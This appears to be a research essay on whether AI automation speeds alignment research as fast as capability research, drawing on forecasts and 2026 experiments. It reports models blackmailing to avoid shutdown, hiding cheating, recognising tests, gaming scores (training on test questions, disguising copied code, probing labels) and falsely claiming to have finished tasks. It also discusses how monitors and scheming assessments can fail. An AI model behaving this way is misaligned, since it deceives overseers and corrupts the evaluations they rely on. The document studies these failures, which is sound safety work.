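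METR's report on Anthropic caused a much bigger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of anyone on the team, had given even odds of it happening before 2029.

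Being behind in February and ahead in November is not necessarily a contradiction, because the grading combined many measures, including computing power and revenue, while the November comparison covered only how much AI speeds up progress at one company. But the November forecast relies heavily on a single estimate whose evidence is mostly secret. By contrast, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even people who fear an AI takeover mostly think such extreme risks are a few years away, not a few months.

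### Ord's doubts about an explosion

Ord thinks a self-sustaining explosion is credible but probably won't happen, for reasons he gave in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026. AI has become good at coding and simple experiments, but research also requires people to choose which experiments to run, notice conceptual problems and invent new designs. Today's methods might be enough if progress comes mostly from small changes that researchers can test one by one, but faster coding may not help much if progress depends on rare creative ideas.

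He also doubts that the recent gains from reinforcement learning in math and coding will carry over to every kind of work. To learn to run a profitable café by the same trial and error, an AI system would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. And even if AI had the full range of human research skills, growing complexity or fundamental limits might cause its progress to level off.

These objections concern the estimate's assumptions more than its arithmetic. AI might not take over all research for many years, which would delay the start of the 17 months. Or *r* might fall below 1 well before the ninth doubling. As Ord also notes, efficiency could rise with little improvement on hard-to-check work, so nine doublings might make AI much cheaper to train without giving it the abilities that define the endpoint.

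METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled is evidence against the view that AI helps only a little. It is weaker evidence against Ord's main doubts, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where he would expect the largest gains. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from about three years to more than a century. He defines transformative AI as AI capable of taking over the world and at least doubling the pace of science.

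He has doubts about an explosion but still worries about automated research, because even a temporary speed-up could bring five years of progress in one year. At the recent rate, five years of software progress is about 13 doublings, which is more than the total needed to reach the endpoint in the estimate.

### Common errors

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that outsiders believe GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 probably share one base model, although OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. Neither the three releases nor the single base model shows how many capability steps there were, although people often count releases as generations.

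The right divisor for today's interval is the speed-up in software progress, because the step consists of software doublings. Cotra's range of two to three cuts a 13.5-month generation to 4.5 to 7 months. Another error is to divide by the speed-up in staff productivity, which Anthropic's staff estimated at 12 times and which would give about five weeks. The gap between the two speed-ups can be much wider when AI does more of the work. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working 30 times as fast, but algorithmic progress is only four times faster.

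The same confusion can make reality look slower than the scenario. METR's figures imply that AI speeds up overall progress at Anthropic by about 1.7 times. The latest version of Agent-1 has a twofold multiplier, but that covers only algorithms, and the scenario attributes about half of progress to growth in computing power. An overall speed-up of 1.7 therefore corresponds to about 2.4 for algorithms alone, which puts Anthropic between Agent-1 and Agent-2.

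Reporting a single number is probably the most misleading error. The 17-month estimate for nine doublings becomes a range of about six months to 34 years across Ho and Whitfill's three 90% intervals for *r*, with β still at 1.01. The length of the first generation is much less uncertain, at roughly 6 to 22 months before any initial speed-up.

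## Which stages of alignment work automation can speed up

If model generations are four months apart, researchers must finish a full alignment iteration in under four months to fit one between generations. The six-month iteration assumed so far was an illustration, and automation will probably shorten some parts of an iteration much more than others. The table splits an iteration into seven stages, ending with the decision whether to deploy the model or use it to build the next one.

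| Stage | What mainly limits its speed | Does capability research have the same limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a failure | Labor to read transcripts, and time in use for failures that tests miss | Partly, but poor performance usually shows up in test scores |
| Reproduce and measure it | Labor and a trustworthy measure | Yes for labor, but its measures are usually better |
| Find the cause | Human judgment, and sometimes computing power | Less often, because developers can use an improvement they can't explain |
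| Devise a fix | Labor and ideas | Yes |
| Train it in | Computing power | Yes |
| Check that it holds | A trustworthy measure and time in use | Partly, but benchmarks give a quick answer |
| Decide whether to proceed | Human judgment | Yes, but a wrong decision is usually cheaper to correct |

### From noticing a failure to training in a fix

The first five stages consist mostly of reading, coding and running experiments, and AI already does a good deal of this work. Leike, now at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude writes almost all of the research code, reads most of the transcripts and runs standard jobs such as evaluations mostly on its own. Claude also runs automated audits, in which an auditing agent tries to get a model to misbehave in a scenario such as an imminent shutdown that the model can prevent only by harming people. A separate model then judges the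 transcript.

Audits mostly find the kinds of failure someone thought to look for, and some failures, like the Hugging Face break-in, appear only when many agents run at once. A company that runs more agents gains experience faster, so automation may reveal some rare failures sooner. It helps less with harms that build up over months of use by people.

Someone also has to review what the monitoring systems find. Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them, according to company figures cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Review can start quickly when a case looks serious. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then took another two and a half hours to stop the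 run.

Once researchers know about a failure, they can often measure it and work to reduce it. Leike gives blackmail as an example. Most of the early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning would blackmail people to prevent their own shutdown. Anthropic responded by adding some example data, new training tasks and synthetic data for the reward model, which scores behavior during training. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward, harmful behavior of this kind fell to almost zero in Anthropic's tests. Automated researchers have since reduced ten other failures that researchers could already measure, although *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) warns that the results may not extend to more open-ended research.

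Finding the cause depends more on judgment. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic researchers identified a dataset that was making the model much more likely to recognize tests. They removed it, and the final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. Other searches could take a lot of computing power. A commenter on *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* quotes an older Anthropic paper, which estimated that finding every feature (roughly, every internal concept) in Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more computation than training the model did.

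Capability researchers can often skip this stage, because a change that raises a score is useful even if nobody knows why it works. Skipping it is riskier in alignment. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* mentions a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model not to show bad intentions in its written reasoning. The training hid the model's cheating but did not remove it.

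Training a model to fix an alignment failure uses the same chips and the same kind of run as other post-training, so anything that shortens those runs shortens this training too. A failure from the base training run would be harder to fix, because researchers might have to compare several expensive runs. Carlsmith treats such failures as an exception. He thinks alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capability experiments, which would give alignment researchers an advantage when chips are scarce.

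### Why checking and deciding may stay slow

The last two stages are the main reason to expect alignment work to speed up less than capability work. Lermen (*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, 2026) argues that capability research gives an automated researcher a score to improve, and that models can't easily fake a high one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the best publicly reported scores rose from around 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Alignment research deals with properties such as honesty or a lack of interest in gaining power, which are hard to define and even harder to score. Alignment researchers also face questions that hardly arise in capability work, such as what a model should do when people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

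A good alignment score can also mislead if the model recognizes the test. Lermen cites Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in only about 1% of transcripts, but Anthropic found signs of this awareness in 29% when it probed the model's internal activity. Suppressing this internal signal modestly increased misaligned behavior. More worryingly, Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned.

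Better tests may be hard to get. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note that a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team wrote for colleagues, compares the feedback available in each field. Developers who want AI to make money can train it first on a simulated trading account, then on a real one, and eventually on the value of a whole company. Each measure is closer to what they want than the last, and a failure costs them money or gets them into legal trouble. An equally direct test of whether a superintelligence is aligned would be to release it and see what happens, but a failure could be catastrophic. Researchers therefore have to use safer, indirect evidence, and they can't confirm that it tracks what they care about.

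Even if AI devised alignment methods, testing them might not get much faster. *Automation collapse* argues that if researchers validate these methods empirically, people will still have to do safety assurance work similar to that needed for human-written methods.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), also from the institute, focuses on the final decision about whether to deploy an AI agent. Before deploying its next agent, a company needs an estimate of how likely the agent is to be scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. This estimate is called an overall safety assessment in the paper. Producing one involves hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An AI trained on human feedback learns to produce work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that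 remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. This can happen even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage the research.

One of these tasks is combining evidence. Ten papers may each suggest that an agent isn't scheming, but if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, they could all be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent has a 50% chance of being a schemer before any testing, and that each paper reports a test that an honest agent always passes and a schemer passes half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a schemer would pass every test, ten passes reduce it only to about 9%.

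A hundred papers of the same kind would also leave it at about 9%. AI agents that share weights and training data may share many assumptions, so a company could produce ten times as much research without getting much closer to a sound decision. Bowkis and colleagues add that iteration corrects such errors in most sciences, because later experiments expose them. In alignment, however, a company might deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

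People won't be able to read everything the agents write. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents would generate about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times as much as 1,000 full-time researchers could read. Agents working on capabilities would write just as much, but their managers could ignore most of it and judge the work by how well the resulting model performed.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the main limit on alignment progress is the need to build institutional capacity, which more intelligence alone does not supply. The paper rejects the assumption that alignment research becomes more productive as AI becomes more capable. Some forecasters rely on this assumption when they expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

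Current practice gives this view some support. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic is considering a requirement for people to review and approve certain decisions as AI takes over more research, but hasn't said which ones. A more capable model could draft such rules in minutes, but the company would still have to adopt them, train staff and find out whether they work. Unlike time in use, much of this work can start before the next model exists, so a company that prepared early would lose less time in a critical period than one that began building its institutions only then.

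### Why alignment work might keep pace

Carlsmith's argument for parity starts from his target, AI that does alignment research as well as the top human experts. If people could eventually work out how to build a safe superintelligence, he argues, AI as good as those experts could too, and much faster. The first such systems would not be superintelligent, so their developers would not have to check work far beyond human understanding. Leike similarly expects alignment researchers to understand what a human-level automated researcher is doing, because it would be working in their own field.

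Carlsmith also thinks evaluation problems would probably slow capability research as well as alignment. Models already cheat on coding tasks, which are central to capability research, and an AI that flattered its developers' theories could give them a bad plan for building better AI. Bowkis and colleagues note that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29% of cases. Companies have strong commercial reasons to fix these problems. They will also want AI to do work that has no simple score, such as designing products and searching for cancer treatments, and methods for checking that work could also help alignment researchers.

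Carlsmith describes a third kind of research, besides empirical and conceptual, that aims only to improve a metric. Capability research includes a lot of this, but it also requires interpreting results and choosing experiments, as in any empirical science. Much alignment research is empirical in the same way, and Carlsmith thinks it has better experimental access than most fields. Researchers can rerun a model under different conditions, look inside it and change what they find there, all at computer speed, whereas biologists have to wait for cells to grow.

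Automated researchers could also work on the checking methods. Carlsmith suggests hiding recent results from an AI's training data and seeing whether people outside the field can use the AI to reproduce them. Researchers could also insert subtle mistakes into arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. Bowkis and colleagues recommend very similar experiments, using finished research projects and problems that experts can judge but non-experts can't. They and Carlsmith differ on how likely such work is to be enough.

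Leike's optimism rests more on recent results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored much better on the automated-audit measure of alignment in September 2025 than Anthropic's models from May, and Opus 4.5 scored better still in November. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved over that period. He calls the measure very imperfect but says other tests and users' impressions agree with it. If models lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, he would have them try many ideas, filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones several times. Judgments of taste take up only a very small part of his colleagues' time, so he expects large gains from automation even if people keep making those judgments.

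By Amdahl's law, though, a task that takes up 5% of working time now would take up about a third of it if everything else became ten times faster. AI was also saving his colleagues less time at the end of 2025 than his description might suggest. In an informal poll around the release of Opus 4.5, alignment managers were willing to give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools, which implies that the tools made each person about 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. The following March, Anthropic's research staff estimated a factor of 4. Much of the gap may be because the models had improved and the two groups were asked different questions.

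Other parts of Leike's account are less encouraging. His team spent a good part of 2025 trying to improve AI's performance on hard tasks that lack clear criteria and made little progress. He also says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what models produce. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also reports that more capable models have been better aligned on several measures, but it argues that the improvement is too small given the higher stakes.

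Carlsmith also acknowledges limits to his comparison. A capability researcher can usually retry a failed training run, while a mistake in a safety assessment might be impossible to undo. The commercial pressure could also produce solutions too late, because companies might first automate capability research, using tasks with clear scores, and turn to biology and other sciences afterwards. In the 17-month estimate, the last six of the nine software doublings take less than seven months. If checking methods arrived half a year after those six doublings began, they would be too late for most of them.

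### The stages in dispute

The speed of alignment research and the speed of capabilities research can only be compared roughly. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that the two fields have no common unit of progress, and that alignment might need more or less research than capabilities do. Researchers need to solve alignment for a given level of capability before models reach it. They might succeed even if automation speeds up alignment research less than capabilities research, provided little alignment work remains, and they might fail even if it speeds up both equally.

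There is little disagreement that automation can speed up devising fixes and training them in. Lermen's argument about scores applies less to these stages, because researchers who already have a usable measure of a failure can test fixes against it, much as capability researchers test ideas against a benchmark. The argument also applies less to reproducing a known failure. However, Bowkis and colleagues warn that even apparently simple jobs involve judgment. An agent that runs an audit has to choose which behaviors to look for, how to build the scenario and how to read the result. In a reply to a reader, Leike agreed that such choices are common but thought most don't matter much.

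The disagreement over how much automation can speed up noticing failures is mostly about what share of important failures resemble known ones. AI can read far more transcripts than people can, but neither Carlsmith nor Leike claims that this would reveal every new kind of failure. If most important failures resemble known ones, this stage could speed up nearly as much as capability research. If many depend on long use or on large groups of agents, researchers may keep finding them by accident.

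Whether automation can speed up finding the cause is more contested. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can reach his target without major conceptual advances that no experiment can test. If he is right, automated researchers could test many possible causes. Lermen thinks researchers can't avoid questions about what alignment means, and answering those would depend on slow human argument. Anthropic's discovery of the dataset behind Opus 4.5's test awareness favors Carlsmith's view, but it concerned a specific habit in a model whose output people could still understand.

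The biggest dispute is over checking that a fix holds. Leike and Carlsmith think researchers can learn a lot about the next models from good measures on today's, as long as models change gradually. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current measures will be enough once models exceed human ability. Part of the evidence will be whether fixes that work on one generation of models still work on the next. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* did not test even a milder case, whether its fixes survive extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

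Larger jumps in capability would make this evidence scarcer, because they leave fewer intermediate models on which to test a fix. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of agents helps align the next, which also relies on a small gap between generations.

Writers disagree about whether the final decision has to be slow. Carlsmith suggests that people could evaluate automated research as it comes in and step in only when they find a problem, so their review would not hold up the work. A commenter on Leike's post objected that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model will tend to make the same ones. Leike replied that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time, and can adjust the agents' instructions when they notice a shared error.

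This depends on people noticing the error, and they may be worse at that than Leike hopes. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. They also report that companies still leave major deployment decisions to people, but human approval adds little protection if the person mostly approves what the agents recommend. They propose giving decision-makers deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many they reject, which would at least show whether the review works.

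The reasons to expect a slower speed-up therefore lead to two different problems. If institutions or a lack of good measures hold alignment back, each iteration will take longer, and researchers will know they are falling behind. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, iterations may finish on schedule but produce fixes that don't work, and the alignment cycle time will look better than it is.

Suppose that checking and deciding take up a quarter of a six-month alignment iteration, and AI makes the other stages ten times faster. The iteration then takes just under two months, and more than three quarters of that time goes to checking and deciding. If AI also did those two stages ten times faster, the iteration would take less than three weeks. With competitors close behind, managers would be under pressure to hand both stages to AI before they knew whether it could do the checking reliably.

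## What experiments on automated research have shown

Several experiments published in 2026 tested how much of an alignment or capability research project AI agents can do by themselves. Some used problems that a computer can score, and one used problems that only an expert can judge. None compared how long a whole alignment iteration takes with and without AI, but they show which parts of an iteration agents can already take over.

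### Alignment problems with a score

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described nine automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and assess alignment experiments with little human help. All nine ran on Claude Opus 4.6. They worked on a small version of the problem people would face if they had to supervise AI smarter than themselves. A weak model labels training examples and gets some of them wrong, and the researcher has to use those labels to train a stronger model as well as correct labels would have done. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

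score = (strong model's result − weak model's result) ÷ (strong model's result with correct labels − weak model's result)

The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than the weak model that taught it, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with entirely correct labels. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies is better.

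Two of the paper's authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. However, the comparison favored the agents. They could invent new methods, while the two people only tuned existing ones. The agents could also start from the people's code, and they worked a total of 800 hours, compared with 112 for two people working eight-hour days for a week.

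*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, from August 2026, deals with misbehavior that models already show, whereas the weak-to-strong task is an analogy for a future problem. It covers ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly picked a method, wrote it up, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and got a score from a separate evaluator.

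The score was the geometric mean of a method's progress on three to five public benchmarks for the same failure, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at math, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents made progress on all ten failures. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%.

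The 28 human researchers each had at least a year in technical AI safety and a published paper on one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

The agents' advantage over people is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the agents learned from roughly 150 scored attempts per failure, while the people never saw how their ideas performed and could not improve them. Picking the best of that many noisy scores also overstates how good the best method is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high, compared with about 1 for the best of four, roughly the number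 of human ideas per failure. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat.

The team doesn't treat the result as a direct comparison either. Chen, Wen and Kirchner first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then dropped "reliably" from the title and added to the summary that the human methods were one-shot. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods. This is attractive because an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

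The two experiments gave different results on whether agents need people to suggest research directions. In the April experiment, agents did much better when each started from a different direction. When they chose their own, they converged on a few approaches. In August, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 runs that didn't. The newer agents may need less guidance, but they also had a shared literature survey that other agents had prepared, and in a single test without it the score fell by almost nine points.

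### Whether the methods work elsewhere

A method that works only on the model and data it came from is of little use for the next generation of models. Wen and colleagues tested two of their agents' methods on math and coding problems. The best one worked on both, and the other failed on coding. They also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training systems, but the half-point improvement was within the noise.

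The method Wen and colleagues tried on Sonnet 4 had scored 0.78 on the small models. It estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples, then corrects the labels using the strong model's own preferences. On Anthropic's data, those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the preferences badly, so the method might still work at scale. Even so, its score on the small models was a poor predictor of its performance on a large one.

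The fixes for the ten failures generalized better. They improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Automated audits with the open-source tool Petri also found almost all the failures less often after training. However, agents that optimized a single benchmark did not find fixes that generalized. The good results depended on people having already built several benchmarks for the same failure.

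The test closest to real development used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reaches 72%. The result is impressive for such a short time, but Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same audit used for the comparison, and the early version had already had some alignment-related training.

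The study reports other limits. It covers only ten failures, all of which public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. It checked for damage to only three kinds of capability, so the fixes may have harmed others. It also didn't test the fixes after further reinforcement learning.

### Capability problems with a score

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) set a similar task for capability research. An agent gets a small base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one chip, and must raise the model's score using any training method. The experiment used four base models and seven benchmarks, from competition math to health advice.

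The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, trained base models to a weighted average score of 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' developers. Without further training, the base models scored 7.5%, or 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples, so much of the agents' gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format.

The agents did better than the developers on some narrow targets. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google also had to train its version to chat, reason and write in many languages, while the agent only had to train for this test.

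Opus 4.6 also powered the agents in the weak-to-strong experiment, where it far outscored the people it was compared with, but on PostTrainBench it got less than half the developers' score. The two comparisons are too different to show that alignment research is easier to automate than capability research. The human baseline in the weak-to-strong experiment was two researchers working for a week, while the one for PostTrainBench was the output of expert teams with thousands of hours of chip time. The agents also had 800 hours for the weak-to-strong task and only ten for each attempt at PostTrainBench.

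Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 is a fairer comparison for the narrow PostTrainBench wins, because in both cases the agent optimized the measure used to judge it. The capability agent beat the official model on its measure, and the alignment agent came close on its own. But the capability agent's Gemma result is one of the best among 28 combinations of model and benchmark, so this comparison doesn't show an advantage for capability work either.

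Capability research has other successes of this kind. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments in which agents beat expert humans at speeding up the training of GPT-2-sized models and at improving the software that runs automated experiments. It also mentions OpenAI's July 2026 claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved OpenAI's researchers several weeks. That contribution doesn't appear in OpenAI's 81-page system card, so the claim is hard to assess.

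The March results for PostTrainBench are also out of date. The best score had already risen from 9.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 23.2% with Opus 4.6 about six months later. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports that several groups have since raised scores further by giving agents a more structured way of working. RSI-Dojo generates post-training tasks in bulk so that developers can train models to do post-training better. Developers could use scored alignment tasks in the same way. Wen and colleagues have released theirs, but someone would have to build many more.

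On this evidence, agents handle alignment problems about as readily as capability problems when both have a clear score. That may change as the alignment problems get harder. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* warns that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which could make alignment improve more slowly than capability. The paper's agents could make 150 attempts because each took about half an hour to train. If each attempt took two days, five agents working in parallel would need 60 days to make that many.

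### How agents game a score

Agents cheated on both kinds of problem. In the weak-to-strong experiment, they chose the most common answer to a math problem, which was usually right, and ran the coding answers to see which ones worked. Either trick let them ignore the weak teacher altogether. Some agents also found the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as around ten over hundreds of hours.

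In the study of ten failures, monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In two thirds of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, though the team notes that its agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

On PostTrainBench, an AI judge flagged Opus 4.6 in 12 of 84 runs (14%), mostly for training on the test questions. In one case the agent renamed functions, apparently to make the copying harder to spot. The 14% rate counts whole runs, so it can't be compared directly with a rate that counts single attempts under different rules. Rank and colleagues were worried because the best-performing agent also broke the rules most often.

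Someone has to catch this cheating before anyone can rely on the results, which uses up some of the time the agents save. So far the time lost seems tolerable. Wen and colleagues write that they spend far less time understanding and checking the agents' ideas than they would coming up with them. They expect this to change if developers train agents only to get good results, because the ideas may then become hard for people to follow.

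### Research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research whose results no computer can score. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. An agent worked on each question and wrote a paper, which the original authors reviewed as they would any other submission. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when a model for spreadsheet-like data receives data unlike what it was built for.

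The agents ran on Opus 4.8, the model that had done well on the ten failures. Each had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and a separate budget for chips. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help, though nine of the team's eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

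The agents had started well, with ideas similar to the authors' own first attempts. They then dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both agents consulted AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than redesigning their experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

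So the agents had good criticism but didn't know how to use it. With a reliable AI reviewer, developers could train agents on open-ended research, using the reviewer's verdicts as a score. But the AI reviewers recommended rejection in nearly every case, and both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers recognize quality or just reject most papers.

A repeat of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software went wrong in much the same way, but this agent spent all its credit in just over two days. The evidence is still thin, because it comes from five runs on two questions and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The team also acknowledges that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. It could not test Anthropic's strongest models. The original authors had worked for months, while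 the agents had six days, but their main complaints were about the choice of data and experiments, not the amount of work.

| | Problems with a score | Questions without a score |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Weak-to-strong training: 0.97, against 0.23 for two researchers. Ten known failures: agents beat the best human idea on all seven compared | Model personas: 2 out of 6, rejected |
| Capability or general AI research | PostTrainBench: 23.2%, against 51.1% for the developers' models, with wins on narrow targets | Unfamiliar data: 1 out of 6, rejected |

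Whether a task has a score seems to matter more than which field it is in. The same model that could reduce a known failure in two days could not produce a publishable answer to an open question in six days, even one about alignment. Each cell in the right-hand column covers only one question, so the difference between 1 and 2 out of 6 is not meaningful.

This could still speed up the two fields unequally if they contain different amounts of scored work. Suppose that scored problems take up 80% of the time in capability research and 50% in alignment research, and that agents do them ten times faster in both. By Amdahl's law, capability research as a whole would go about 3.6 times faster and alignment research only 1.8 times faster. These shares are invented, and the real ones are unknown. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended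 research, and that share matters as much as how good the agents are.

### What the experiments leave untested

In the alignment experiments, people had already found the failure and built a way to measure it. The agents did not have to explain why a model misbehaved, because a method that lowered the benchmark score was enough. Of the four parts of an alignment iteration, the agents did the fix and some of the checking. Wen and colleagues therefore expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move to designing evaluations.

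Nobody in these experiments asked an agent to find a kind of failure that people didn't already know about. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* suggests starting by training a model on the history of earlier AI generations to predict which failures the next one will show. Researchers could test the predictions when that generation arrived. The forecaster would learn slowly, because each generation provides only one more test and only three generations remain in the worked estimate.

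Of these experiments, only the one on personas required much judgment about concepts. Its reviewers complained that the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied and that one of its measures might partly assume what it was supposed to show. Mistakes like these would matter most in deciding what counts as an honest or aligned model. A single failed attempt can't show how often agents make them, or how quickly newer agents are improving.

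The experiments also provide little evidence about checking a system that is more capable than the checker. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the teacher model was weaker than the student model, but the agents doing the research were far more capable than both, and the evaluator had the correct labels. With an AI more capable than any person, no one would have a full set of correct labels.

Sonnet 5 aligned a slightly more capable model, Opus 4.8, which scores two points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 4.5 points per software doubling, a generation of three doublings adds 13.5 points, so the gap in the experiment was about a seventh of a generation.

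### How to compare the two speed-ups

These experiments compare agents with people, but testing whether AI speeds up alignment research as much as capability research would require comparing people who use AI with people who don't, in both fields. Researchers could pair alignment and capability projects that experts expect to need the same amount of work, randomly decide which teams may use agents, and time each project from start to finish, including review. If AI cut capability projects from 12 weeks to 3 and alignment projects from 24 weeks to 8, capability research would be sped up fourfold and alignment research threefold. The unpublished questions that Kirgis and colleagues used would be a good source of projects, since the original authors can judge the results in detail.

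The alignment projects would need more than time, because some fixes won't last. Researchers would have to test each fix again after further reinforcement learning and on the next model. If AI tripled the number of fixes a team completes in a year, but the share that still work on the next model fell from 80% to 40%, the team would produce only 1.5 times as many lasting fixes.

Company records could give a rougher answer sooner. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI produces and how well they oversee it. Companies could report AI's share separately for safety and capability work. In Anthropic's data for July, safety work's share of computing power was about twice as large in AI-driven research as in research overall, which is some evidence that safety researchers there use AI heavily. But a team can use a lot of computing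 power without finishing its projects any sooner.

No published study seems to have made the full comparison yet, and the November 2026 work on RSI-Dojo covers only capability. The comparison is difficult partly because it takes so long. If an alignment iteration takes six months without AI, the teams working without it would finish at about the time Anthropic completed another three software doublings at its recent pace. The result would describe agents already a generation old.

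## How many alignment iterations fit, and what changes the number

In the central case of the worked estimate, the three generations take 10.5, 4.6 and 2.0 months. The number of alignment iterations that fit in each generation is its length divided by the time one iteration takes. The table uses six months per iteration for the first generation and varies how much AI speeds up alignment work after that. These inputs are assumptions, so the results are illustrations rather than forecasts.

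| Alignment work | First generation (10.5 months) | Second generation (4.6 months) | Third generation (2.0 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 1.75 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Same speed-up as capability research | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Half of the work impossible to speed up | 1.75 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Capability research goes about 2.3 times as fast in the second generation as in the first, and about 5.2 times as fast in the third. If alignment work speeds up equally, an iteration shrinks from 6 months to 2.6 and then 1.1, so each generation still has time for 1.75 iterations. If alignment work doesn't speed up at all, an iteration started at the beginning of the third generation is only a third done when the next model arrives.

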